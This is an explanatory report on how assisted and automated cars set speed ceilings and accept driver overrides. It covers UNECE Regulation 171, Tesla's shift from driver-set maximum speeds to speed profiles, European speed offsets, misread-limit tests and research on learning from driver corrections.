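# Driver override and adjustable speed limits in assisted and automated driving

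## How an assisted car's speed is set and overridden

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed while a person at the wheel watches the road. The driver usually sets an adjustable maximum speed, which the car then observes. The driver can also override the car at any moment by pressing a pedal or turning the steering wheel.

Both controls have become controversial, largely because of Tesla. In October 2025 it stopped letting American drivers set an exact maximum speed and gave them a choice of preset driving styles instead. In Europe it offers drivers a margin above the speed limit, which they could at first set as high as 50%, and several governments objected. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

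### Assistance and automation

The SAE J3016 standard defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2, which is what "driver assistance" means here, the car controls both at once and the driver must supervise. Automated driving starts at Level 3, where the system performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as on a motorway, and the person need not supervise while it is active.

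Tesla's FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in autumn 2026. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), said while assessing the system that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver must stay alert and ready to take control immediately.

Level 2 and Level 3 cars can look alike to the driver, since both steer and hold a speed, but they differ in what the manufacturer has built the system to handle. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, explains that an automated system must by definition manage every situation reasonably expected within its conditions, without further help from the driver. A Level 2 system, which the regulation calls a Driver Control Assistance System (DCAS), has no such duty. It may fail to recognise some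 conditions, and the driver must always be the one to notice and act, so responsibility for the car never passes to the system.

UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, applies the same reasoning to the traffic rules for manoeuvres such as lane changes. These rules vary so much between countries that a system may not be able to follow them all, so the regulation relies on the driver to comply with those the system misses. Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as "the system's primary means of risk management".

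### From speed limit to speed

An assisted car goes through several steps between detecting a road sign and braking. Porsche engineers describe these steps for one of the company's production systems in Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*. That system is Level 1 because the driver steers, but a Level 2 system has to perform the same speed-control tasks.

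The car first detects the speed limit. The Porsche takes the legal speed from a digital map and checks it against the signs that its camera recognises. Tesla's FSD also combines cameras with map data, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. Detecting the limit is difficult because some limits apply only at certain times or in certain circumstances, and some follow from the type of road without any sign. A camera can also pick up a sign that belongs to another road. *Speed Assist Systems Test Protocol* (2025), which the European safety-rating body Euro NCAP wrote for lorries, has testers drive at least 100 km on public roads and look for these errors, including limits picked up from side roads, bridges overhead and stickers on other vehicles.

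Next the car applies a ceiling, which may be the detected limit, a speed the driver has set, or the detected limit plus a margin called a speed offset.

The ceiling is only an upper bound, and much of the time the car drives below it. The Porsche system calculates a comfortable speed for the road ahead, slowing before bends, turns and roundabouts, and it slows further when its sensors find a slower vehicle in front. In simplified form:

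target speed = the lowest of (ceiling, speed for the bend, speed for the traffic ahead)

A car travelling at speed *v* through a bend of radius *r* undergoes a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. UNECE's rules ordinarily let the system keep a passenger car in its lane at up to 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, that allows a speed of √(3 × 50), or about 12.2 metres per second (44 km/h). A driver who raises the maximum speed from 55 to 75 km/h should therefore notice no difference in that bend, but a large one on the empty straight after it.

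Finally, the car accelerates or brakes to reach the target speed, and designers choose when it starts. The Porsche system accelerates only after passing a sign for a higher limit, but it slows to a lower limit by the time it reaches the sign.

Traficom calls Tesla's software an end-to-end system that operates as a single entity instead of as separate parallel functions, so the steps above describe what the software has to achieve more than how Tesla has built it. The software also has a "contextual" speed setting that ties the ceiling less closely to the limit by letting the car adapt to the speed of other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

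The driver can intervene at several points in this chain. UNECE allows manufacturers to let the driver confirm or reject a change to the speed ceiling before it takes effect, so the driver can catch a misread sign. The driver can also change the ceiling directly with a lever, scroll wheel or touchscreen. The pedals change the car's actual speed, the last step in the chain, without altering the earlier steps.

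### Four ways to change the speed

A driver can set a maximum speed in advance and let the software choose the car's speed below it. UNECE calls this the *driver-set maximum speed*, "the maximum speed of DCAS operation set by the driver". It may be an absolute speed, such as 100 km/h, or it may be set relative to the speed limit. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, described a relative setting in an early test version of FSD. Drivers could choose a fixed margin above the limit or a percentage of up to 30%. With a fixed margin of 5 mph, the car would never exceed 40 mph on a 35 mph road.

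UNECE defines the *current maximum speed* as "the maximum speed up to which the system will control the vehicle". It has a separate term for this because the maximum can come from either the speed the driver set or the speed limit the car has detected.

A driver who chooses a speed profile does not set a number. Tesla's American profiles range from Sloth to Mad Max. According to the company's release notes, which the tracking site Tessie published as *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel now changes the profile "rather than your precise max speed offset selection". A more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed, and Mad Max also changes lanes more often than the next profile down. The driver can therefore choose faster or slower driving but not by how much, and cannot get Mad Max's higher speed without its more frequent lane changes.

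UNECE defines *driver override* as "any action taken by the driver to temporarily intervene" in the assistance, through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. If the driver presses the accelerator harder than the system would, the car speeds up, and when the driver lets go, the system takes over again with the same current maximum speed as before. If the driver brakes harder than the system would, speed control stops until the driver takes a separate action to restore it. The driver can override the steering assistance by turning the wheel, which must not take more than 50 newtons of effort, roughly the force needed to lift 5 kg.

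The driver must be able to disengage (switch off) the assistance at any time, and the car may not then switch to another system that keeps steering it or holding its speed, such as ordinary cruise control. Once disengaged, the assistance no longer limits the car's speed or supports the driver. A Level 2 system must also be off whenever the driver starts the car, whatever mode the driver used last.

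These definitions come from the regulation's original text. UN experts have since drafted a second series of amendments, which covers speed-limit assistance among many other topics, and sent it to a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

In the Porsche study, researchers lent two cars to colleagues for a week of commuting, asked them to use the system as much as possible, and had them record by voice why they intervened. The 17 drivers with usable data intervened 3,335 times over 4,334 km, or once every 1.7 minutes, counting both pedal presses and changes to the set speed.

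With each driver weighted equally, 25.6% of the interventions adjusted the speed on a straight road. In nearly two thirds of those cases, the driver used the lever to raise the set speed slightly above the legal limit, and in about a fifth, the driver used the accelerator to exceed it. Another 14.4% of interventions adjusted the speed for a bend, turn or roundabout. A further 5.3% corrected a wrong speed limit, and the researchers often could not tell whether the error came from the map or the sign recognition.

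This was a small group of experienced users at one company, driving mostly outside towns, so the exact shares will not carry over to other drivers. But the preference for the lever makes sense, because someone who wants to go a little faster for several kilometres would rather raise the set speed once than hold a pedal down. Two of the 17 drivers never set a speed above the limit.

### Whose ceiling prevails

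The driver, the owner, the manufacturer and the law can each limit an assisted car's speed. Tesla's Parental Controls let an owner restrict what another driver may do, and their default speed setting is 5 mph above the road's limit, as Teslarati noted. A fleet manager can similarly restrict employees who drive company vehicles. The manufacturer sets the range of speeds at which the system works and the largest offset from the speed limit that a driver may choose. UNECE bars Level 2 systems from assisting above the highest speed limit in the country where the car is driving, and limiters hold lorries in Europe to 90 km/h on any road, as Euro NCAP's protocol explains.

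Here, an *operator-set limit* is a speed ceiling that a person in charge of the car, usually the driver but sometimes the owner or fleet manager, sets in advance. Legal limits and caps that the manufacturer has written into the software are not operator-set. Tesla's European offset is operator-set, although the driver picks it from a range that Tesla chose and a public authority approved. A driver using Mad Max in the United States has not set such a limit, because the software determines the speed.

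If a car enforces two speed ceilings, the lower one applies. For example, according to Traficom's account of FSD, an offset of 50% on a Finnish motorway with a limit of 100 km/h would allow 150 km/h, but the system does not exceed the national motorway maximum of 120 km/h.

A posted speed limit binds the driver whether or not the car enforces it. If the driver sets 60 in a 50 zone and the system allows it, the car will drive at 60 and the driver will be speeding. UNECE's rules deal with this mainly when the limit changes. If the same car then passes a 30 sign, its maximum speed must drop to 30 automatically, because the detected limit is now below the current maximum. A driver who has chosen 40 in a 50 zone and comes to a 70 sign keeps the 40, because it is lower than both limits. For cases in between, such as a driver-set 60 when the limit rises from 50 to 70, the manufacturer decides what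 the car does and documents it for the approval authority.

UNECE's original text also prohibits a standing offset above the detected speed limit. Tesla's system reached European roads through a separate procedure for new technology, which Traficom says can be used even for designs incompatible with established requirements.

An override is not part of this ranking. The driver can use the accelerator to exceed the assistance's speed ceiling, whoever set it, though the system may no longer assist above the national maximum speed. A lorry's limiter cannot be overridden this way, because it limits the vehicle itself and not only the assistance.

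### The arithmetic of an offset

A percentage offset raises the car's permitted speed in proportion to the limit it detects. In a 50 km/h zone, a 10% offset permits 55 km/h and a 50% offset permits 75 km/h. Tesla drivers in Europe have had both percentages as their maximum offset. On 3 November 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved FSD in Europe, announced that it had accepted Tesla's request to cut the maximum from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026), the offset will also reset to zero each time the driver starts the car, and the other speed functions will be off by default.

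The calculation changes when the car gets the limit wrong. The table gives the resulting ceilings in km/h.

| Actual limit | Limit the car detects | No offset | 10% offset | 50% offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 45 |

If the car misreads a 30 km/h sign as 50, a driver with a 10% offset has a ceiling of 55 km/h, which is 83% above the real limit. With a 50% offset, the ceiling is 75 km/h, two and a half times the limit. The smaller offset cuts the possible excess from 45 km/h to 25 km/h, but 20 km/h of the remainder comes from the misreading, which no cap on offsets can remove. Warnings do not help much either, because a car that compares its speed with the detected limit will not warn a driver who is doing 48 km/h in that 30 zone.

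In July 2026, Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days in Belgium. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 signs, yet it often gave the limit as 50. The group compared this to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver" that the limit was 50.

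The average speed does not show whether the car had the wrong limit. A car that takes the limit to be 50 may well average 44 in town traffic, but a car that reads the sign correctly and has a 50% offset may drive at up to 45. The article does not give the testers' offset. The wrong number on the screen is better evidence that the car had the wrong limit, but it comes from a short test by a campaigning group, and RDW said it would need a thorough evaluation before drawing conclusions.

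A fixed maximum speed set by the driver does not rise when the car overestimates the speed limit. If the driver sets a maximum of 30 and the car wrongly detects a limit of 50, the maximum stays at 30, because UNECE's rule keeps the driver's setting when it is lower.

One argument for offsets, reported by Traficom, is that drivers need some flexibility when the system makes the opposite mistake and reads a limit that is too low. In the last row of the table, the car takes a 50 zone for a 30 zone, so the driver would need an offset of 67% to reach the legal speed. The old maximum offset allows 45 and the new one allows 33. To drive at 50, the driver has to hold down the accelerator.

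## How Tesla replaced the driver's speed setting with profiles

Tesla replaced the set speed with profiles for its American drivers in three steps. It first made the set speed optional, then brought it back as a maximum, and then removed it.

### From a set speed to five profiles

In version 11 of FSD, the driver's set speed was a target. The car drove at that speed on a clear road, much as it would on cruise control, but the software could sometimes exceed it. According to Kevin Armstrong's *Tesla FSD Beta v12 Adds New Automatic Speed Setting*, version 11.4.7 could temporarily raise the maximum above the driver's setting to keep up with other vehicles. The display then showed the message "Maintaining speed for traffic flow".

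Version 12 came with an option called Automatic Set Speed Offset. When it was on, the car chose the speed it calculated to be "most natural" from the road type, traffic, conditions, speed limit and selected driving style (Chill, Average or Assertive), and the display showed "Auto" instead of a maximum speed. Drivers who left the option off kept their own set speed. According to the version 12 edition of Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the set speed starts at the detected limit plus any offset the driver has chosen. If the car cannot determine the limit, it adds the offset to its current speed.

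In October 2024, version 12.5.6 changed the driver's speed setting from a target to a maximum. Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6* relays an explanation that Phil Duan, an engineer on Tesla's AI team, gave to FSD tester Chuck Cook. In version 11, drivers could make the car go to a set speed, but now the software chose its own speed, up to a maximum that the driver set as a percentage above the marked limit. Tesla also renamed the driving styles Chill, Standard and Hurry, and at first applied them only on highways. Chill stayed in the slower lanes, while Hurry used the faster ones and drove closer to the maximum.

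By version 13, the driver used the scroll wheel to set both the maximum speed and the driving style. According to the April 2025 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, rolling the wheel changed the maximum, and pushing it left or right changed the style, which was Standard by default. The car proposed a maximum based on the detected speed limit, the style and other factors such as the speed of nearby vehicles. It displayed this maximum in blue so the driver could see and correct it.

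Version 14 removed the driver's maximum speed setting in October 2025. Duan wrote that it was "still too complicated, so we deleted it altogether", in a post quoted in Larry Magid's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*. Rolling the scroll wheel changed the speed profile instead. Tesla also added Sloth, which is slower than Chill, and Mad Max, which is faster than Hurry. Mad Max arrived with version 14.1.2, according to Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode’s killer feature*.

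### What an American driver can set

Owners disagree about what they can still adjust. In a Cybertruck Owners Club forum thread started by the user browncowboy, one owner mentioned driving with a 10 mph offset, and another replied that offsets do not work with FSD.

In Tesla's manual for current American cars, speed profiles have replaced the driver's speed setting. The April 2025 edition had a section on changing the maximum speed. The May 2026 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* instead has a section on choosing a speed profile, and lists no setting in miles per hour or percent. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* explains that the old offset remains only as a warning and no longer limits the car's speed. The first owner could therefore have an offset, and the second could be right that it made no difference to FSD.

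The driver picks a profile on the touchscreen or with the scroll wheel, and the car keeps that choice for the next drive. Tesla describes each profile in a single line:

- **Sloth** drives under the speed limit.
- **Chill** drives in slower lanes and makes minimal lane changes.
- **Standard** drives at "normal speed" and adjusts to the flow of traffic.
- **Hurry** drives faster and changes lanes more often.
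- **Mad Max** drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes.

Sloth is the only profile that Tesla defines by the speed limit. Besides the profile, the software uses navigation data, historical data from other Teslas, the speed of other vehicles on the road and posted speed limits. The manual does not explain how the software weighs these inputs, but the posted limit is only one of them and not a ceiling. Release notes from 2026, which the update-tracking site Teslascope published, warn that the speed "may differ from the speed limit" and leave the driver responsible for it.

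The historical data is probably the hardest input for drivers to anticipate, because they can see a sign or a line of faster cars but not how other Teslas have driven the same road.

Tesla changed the default profile from Standard to Sloth in software version 2025.44, for new cars and for owners turning on FSD for the first time, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). By then both Chill and Standard could exceed the posted limit, so a first-time user who kept the old default could speed without having chosen to. With Sloth as the default, a new user has to pick a faster profile first.

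### Speeds that drivers have recorded

The manual gives no speeds for the profiles, so the figures below come from individual drivers' reports of their own driving. Magid tried every profile except Mad Max in a 2024 Model 3. In late November 2025, a Teslarati writer described driving with the next major update in *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far*. Electrek's editor-in-chief, Fred Lambert, was using Standard in Quebec when a police officer caught the car on radar. The slowest Mad Max figure comes from a January 2026 post reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*.

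| Profile | Speed limit | Speed reported | Source and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Not given | Within the limit | Magid, 14.1.4 |
| Chill | Not given | A couple of mph over | Magid, 14.1.4 |
| Standard | 20 mph | 30 mph | Magid, 14.1.4 |
| Standard | 65 mph | About 70 mph | Magid, 14.1.4 |
| Standard | Not given | 4–5 mph over | Teslarati, 14.2.1 |
| Standard | 50 km/h (31 mph) | 78 km/h (48 mph) | Electrek, version 14 |
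| Hurry | 65 mph | 75 mph | Magid, 14.1.4 |
| Hurry | 55 mph | 65 mph | Teslarati, 14.2.1 |
| Mad Max | 35 mph | 32 mph | Teslarati, January 2026 |

The 20 mph limit was in a school zone. Magid drove past the school during school hours, after checking that no children were around. The screen showed the correct limit, but the car went 30 mph. A single percentage offset would not produce both of Magid's results for Standard. Driving at 70 mph in a 65 mph zone is about 8% over the limit, and an 8% offset would have capped the car below 22 mph outside the school.

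Lambert's dashcam recording shows that FSD was active and that nobody was pressing the accelerator. It does not show the profile, so Lambert's account is the only evidence for that. Other owners have told Lambert that their cars do the same on that road. The history of other Teslas there or a wrong speed limit in the map might explain such a local pattern.

Mad Max has the widest range. The Teslarati writer found that in version 14.2.1 it drove much like the surrounding traffic, which was moving in the low to mid-80s in a 55 mph zone on a holiday weekend. An owner in the forum thread was fined after an officer reported following the car at up to 88 mph in a 65 mph zone. Another member said FSD does not go that fast, and the fined owner then recalled seeing 84 mph on the car's recording.

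### What drivers lost

The old setting let drivers know the car's maximum speed in advance. Lambert used to allow 15 km/h over the limit, which would have capped the car at 65 km/h on the road where it reached 78. However, the April 2025 manual expresses the offset as a percentage, and the 30% that gives 65 km/h in a 50 zone would allow 130 on a highway with a limit of 100. A driver who wanted the same margin on every road had to keep adjusting the speed with the scroll wheel.

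The number was also useful for driving slowly. One owner in the forum thread lives in a community with a 25 mph limit and some stretches of 15 or 10. The owner used version 13 there almost all the time, setting the speed by hand, but has to disengage version 14 repeatedly because it detects the limit as 30 or 45. Sloth cannot reliably solve this, because a speed below 45 can still be well over 25. browncowboy misses the same control in freezing rain, snow and poor visibility, and on winding canyon roads, where the posted limit may be correct but too fast.

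Drivers also lost the ability to choose speed and driving style separately. In version 13, they could combine Hurry with a maximum at the legal limit, or Chill with a higher one. In version 14, the five profiles follow a single scale from slow and calm to fast and busy. The Teslarati writer would separate speed and style by having the profiles control behaviour such as overtaking while the car's speed follows the traffic. In version 14.2.1, the writer sometimes switched from Mad Max to Hurry to stop the car from passing slower vehicles on the right, and the car then slowed so abruptly that the writer's body shifted forward.

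Finally, a software update can change how fast a profile drives, whereas a 10% offset stays the same. Another owner in the thread remembered Hurry driving 10 mph over the limit and Standard 5 mph over, which is close to what the Teslarati writer found in version 14.2.1. After version 14.2.2.2, the same owner had to keep pressing the accelerator in Hurry to exceed the limit. Traffic and roads differ between these accounts, so they do not measure the change precisely. But the two drivers agree closely about the earlier behaviour, which makes it more likely that the software changed and not just the conditions.

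### What remains

The driver can still override the profile with the pedals, but pressing the brake switches FSD off, so it is a poor way to slow down slightly. The driver can choose a slower profile instead, but Sloth is the slowest. In version 13, the driver could lower the maximum speed by a few miles per hour without switching FSD off.

An owner can also cap the car's speed. browncowboy found that FSD observes this cap, that the driver can change it only in Park and that it cannot be set below 50 mph. These details match *Speed Limit Mode*, a page from an older Tesla manual, which gives a range of 50 to 90 mph. A four-digit PIN protects the setting. The car chimes when it comes within about 3 mph of the cap, and the owner's phone receives a notification.

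The operator sets this limit, but it is a poor substitute for the scroll wheel. It has no effect in a school zone or on a residential street, where the car should be driving far below 50 mph. The owner in the 25 mph community hoped to set it to 25 mph, but the range does not go that low. A driver who runs into snow on a highway would have to park before lowering it.

The cap also applies to manual driving, and another owner in the thread objected that it could prevent a driver from accelerating out of danger. That owner recommends Chill for bad weather and notes that FSD slows down by itself in heavy rain. In one downpour, FSD held the car to 60 mph even when the owner pressed the accelerator.

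A driver who prefers an ordinary set speed can use Tesla's cruise control instead of FSD. The two are not available together, and the car has to be in Park to switch between them.

Some owners still had the old maximum well after October 2025. Cars with Hardware 3, the computer that Tesla introduced in 2019, stayed on version 12.6 while newer cars moved to versions 13 and 14. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Tesla promised these cars a "V14-lite" for late June, Teslarati reported. Settings also differ between countries. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still listed a Max Speed Offset in its March 2026 Australian edition and in its August 2026 edition for Model S cars built up to 2020 and sold in Mexico.

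### The "anti-pattern" post

On 3 August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that "Max speed control is an anti pattern." In programming, an anti-pattern is a common solution that looks sensible but causes more trouble than it prevents. He added that Tesla was working on learning each user's implied preferences instead.

EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories, says in its blog post *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* that Elluswamy was answering a tester who hoped the setting would never return. According to the post, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in July that a coming release would remember drivers' interventions. As EVANNEX describes the plan, the car would learn from each time the driver pressed the accelerator or slowed it down, and gradually adjust its speed to match. Tesla had given no release date.

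Many of the replies that Teslarati collected were critical. One owner wrote that Tesla should either bring the setting back or accept liability for speeding tickets. An Australian owner appreciated the idea but said that wrong speed zones were the main reason for disengaging FSD. That complaint is about the car detecting the wrong limit and may not concern the missing maximum, since the Australian manual still listed an offset in March. A driver can correct a wrong limit more easily with a maximum than with a profile.

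Replies to a post on X may not represent Tesla owners in general. The Teslarati writer is more sympathetic to FSD, having used it for over 72% of the miles driven since version 14 came out, but still changes profiles constantly and often worries about getting a ticket, even in Standard. The writer also points out that Tesla wants drivers to disengage less often, yet many drivers name speed as a major reason for disengaging.

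### The European version

Tesla drivers in Europe have two settings, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. They do not get the American profiles.

The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* dates from August 2026, before the cut in the largest offset. It explains that Contextual Max Speed lets the software adjust the maximum speed based on what the cameras detect. The driver can still raise or lower the maximum, which appears on the display, with the scroll wheel. As in version 13, the car may drive slower than the maximum.

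Turning on Contextual Max Speed brings the European system closer to the American one, because the software then helps set the ceiling. With it off and the offset at zero, the ceiling should start at the detected limit. The Belgian campaign group Johanna.be used those settings in its July test, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026). The car still exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches with a 30 km/h limit. The group reported that the car's highest speeds on those stretches averaged 44 km/h.

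These settings rule out a large offset as the explanation. The car displayed too high a limit on about 90% of the stretches, so misread limits are the most likely cause. Carscoops also says the car was in "Standard mode", but the Dutch manual lists no such setting.

The test car ran version 14.2.2.6, so version 14 can work with a maximum that the driver sets. Tesla's removal of that maximum in the United States was therefore a choice about the controls, not a technical necessity. Tesla dropped the manual offset for American drivers but kept it in Europe, although EVANNEX suggests that dropping it would help Tesla answer the Swedish and French governments' objections to speeding.

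### Other makers' controls

The Porsche system described earlier keeps the older arrangement, in which the driver sets a speed and the software slows the car below it when necessary.

European safety tests for lorries assume a similar control. Euro NCAP (2025) defines a lorry's adjustable speed as one set voluntarily, based on the speedometer reading and including the driver's offset. Profiles such as Chill and Hurry would not give testers a speed to check.

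## The case for letting the software choose the speed

Ashok Elluswamy gave no reasons in his post calling maximum speed control an anti-pattern. Part of the argument comes from his account of how Tesla's software works, and Tesla owners and accessory sellers have added more.

### What a fixed ceiling misses

A driver who sets a maximum speed has to choose it before seeing the road ahead. A setting of 100 km/h stays at 100 in rain, fog and faster traffic. A percentage offset changes only with the speed limit. BASENOR's *Tesla FSD and Speed Limits* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, compares capable software to a skilled driver, who does not need a passenger to announce a top speed in advance.

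A maximum speed set by the driver constrains the software only when the best speed is higher, which happens mainly around other vehicles. Rain and fog are poor examples of this problem because they call for slower driving, which the maximum still allows.

In *55 mph setting in a 45 mph zone*, a forum discussion with Edphonse and others, a Cybertruck owner described such a case. The car is already at its maximum, 5 mph above the limit, and needs to change lanes. The next lane is clear ahead, but a car in that lane is a couple of lengths behind and travelling at the same speed. Speeding up a little would open a gap, but FSD cannot exceed the maximum, and slowing down might not work either.

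Overtaking can raise the same problem even when the car stays within the speed limit. Suppose a lorry is doing 80 km/h on a road with a limit of 100, and the car behind has to gain 60 metres to pass it. The pass takes about 22 seconds if the driver has set a maximum of 90, compared with about 11 seconds at 100.

The driver could press the accelerator to exceed a low speed ceiling, but Tesla's Dutch manual warns that the car may then not brake for obstacles or hold its lane in bends. The driver may therefore lose some of the assistance in the middle of a manoeuvre. Letting the software choose the speed would avoid this, but so would a ceiling that the car could briefly exceed, as in FSD version 11.4.7.

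Designers can also argue that a fully automated car would not need the control, because a robotaxi passenger does not supervise the driving and has little reason to set a maximum speed. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5*, Tesla now uses one unified model for FSD, its Robotaxi service and Summon, which moves a car with nobody in it. A speed setting that only supervising drivers use is an extra feature to build and test. But those drivers are the ones who have FSD today, and they still pay the speeding fines, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026).

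All of this assumes that the software judges speed well. Edphonse, who used FSD for over 1,200 miles of a road trip, found that the Standard setting drove 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, even though the car had the correct limit and there was no real traffic to keep up with.

### How a learned system arrives at a speed

In a conventional system, engineers write rules that calculate a target speed. Tesla replaced most of those rules with a single neural network, which Elluswamy (2025) described in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. The network takes in the route, the car's motion and video from seven or eight cameras. Thirty seconds of this input can amount to about two billion tokens, the units of data that the network processes. The network reduces these to roughly two tokens, the next steering action and the next acceleration.

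The network therefore does not have to calculate a target speed at all. The car's speed builds up from many small accelerations:

new speed = current speed + acceleration × length of the time step

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² lasting a tenth of a second adds 0.05 m/s. The network then processes new images and produces another acceleration. On a clear road, the car settles at the speed where these accelerations average zero.

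The accelerations reflect the network's training. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page about FSD's European approval, describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". If the drivers in the recordings slow down on wet roads, the network can learn to do so without a written rule for rain. It can learn from speed limit signs in the same way, as one of many features of a scene that correlate with how fast people drive. But if the recorded drivers usually exceed the limit on wide, empty roads, a network that imitates them faithfully will exceed it too.

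Elluswamy prefers learning over rules because "codifying human values is really difficult". A car can brake early and gently for an obstacle or late and hard, and the best choice depends on its speed and the situation. In one of his examples, a car must weigh driving through a puddle against briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. In another, a vehicle ahead spins on a highway, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 m/s² (about 14 km/h each second) before the vehicle has hit the barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's path.

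Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve also trained one model for the whole driving task, and that the company argued such a model adapts more easily to new cities.

These are good reasons to let a network decide when to brake and where to steer, but weaker reasons to remove a maximum speed, since the car could still have avoided the puddle and braked for the spinning vehicle with a maximum in place. Elluswamy has also written, in a post quoted by Teslarati, that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". This is doubtful for speed, because the data record how fast people drove, not how fast they would want other cars to drive past their homes.

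### Adding a hard ceiling

The simplest way to limit a learned driver's speed is to cut any acceleration that would take the car past the ceiling. This can work poorly when a network chooses steering and acceleration together. Suppose the network starts a lane change at 68 mph that would work if the car accelerated to 75, but a limiter holds it at 70. The car is now too slow for the steering the network chose. The network can react to the shrinking gap at the next step, but the car may hesitate or turn back.

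*UniConFlow* (2025), a paper on robot motion, describes the drawbacks of the usual methods for making a network's plans obey constraints. Engineers can train the network to obey certain constraints, but it may not obey new ones. They can steer its output towards obeying them, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. They can also correct the finished plan, but this moves it away from the behaviour the network has learned.

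Newer methods try to provide the guarantee with fewer drawbacks in flow-matching models, which start from random numbers and gradually turn them into a plausible path. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025) argue in *HardFlow* that forcing every intermediate stage to obey the constraint makes the results worse, so they steer the process to make the finished path obey it exactly. *GuideFlow* (2025) builds constraints such as staying on the road and avoiding collisions into a planner for self-driving cars. Tesla has not said that FSD generates paths this way, but the research shows that learned planning and hard constraints can work together. A single maximum speed is also a much simpler constraint than avoiding a moving obstacle.

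Tesla's own cars provide more direct evidence. In Europe, the network already chooses its speed below a ceiling that the driver can adjust. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10* suggest that even the American profiles involve a maximum. The technical difficulty is therefore a reason to design the ceiling carefully. For example, the network could take the ceiling as an input, so that it plans lane changes it can complete.

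### Learning from the driver's corrections

In July 2026, Elon Musk promised a car that learns from its driver. He was replying to a well-known Tesla enthusiast whose car often left the carpool lane or fast lane too early. 赵 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好*, noted that Musk gave no technical details. Tesla had not said whether the learning would take place in the car or on its servers, or whether drivers who share a car could have separate preferences.

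Tesla began releasing the next major version, FSD v15, to customers with newer Model Ys in the United States and Canada in November (Schock, *Tesla FSD v15 startet*, 2026). In its announcement, Tesla promises more natural speeds in school zones and bad weather (纯电星球News, *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍*, 2026). The car also learns route preferences for the start and end of a trip from the Tesla fleet, and it can slow down for speed cameras, which would be unnecessary if it always kept to the limit. Tesla does not mention learning an individual driver's speed in the announcement and has still not published a method for doing so.

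A hypothetical example shows how the simplest method could work. The car chooses 60 km/h on a certain kind of road, and the driver brakes to 52. The software moves its estimate of the driver's preferred speed part of the way towards 52, and a number called the learning rate determines how far:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (driver's speed − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.2, the new estimate of the preferred speed is 60 + 0.2 × (52 − 60) = 58.4 km/h. If the driver brakes to 52 on four more drives, it falls to about 54.6. A higher rate would lower the estimate faster, but a single accidental press of the pedal would also distort it more.

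Porsche engineers have tested a more elaborate version with drivers. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) adjusted the speed separately for each stretch of a route. Earlier research had found that drivers intervene consistently at particular places, such as one bend on their commute, but not at similar places elsewhere.

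Drivers are probably dissatisfied before they press a pedal, so the algorithm moves the start of each correction back by up to three seconds of driving. For example, if the driver presses a pedal between the 100-metre and 200-metre points of a route, the correction starts at 50 metres. Because people tend to overcorrect, the algorithm then averages the driver's speed with the car's own (equivalent to a learning rate of 0.5) and smooths the result. If the car takes a bend at 60 km/h and the driver speeds up to 70, the car takes it at 65 on the next drive, and at 67.5 after another correction to 70. The software copies changes to the set speed without averaging them.

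The researchers recruited 43 regular users of driver assistance at one company. In a moving simulator, each drove a 4.5 km country route several times, first with the ordinary system and then with the learning one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Ratings of the speeds rose more, from 3.06 to 4.14, and 40 of the 43 drivers preferred the learned speeds. The share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 54.68% to 22.97%.

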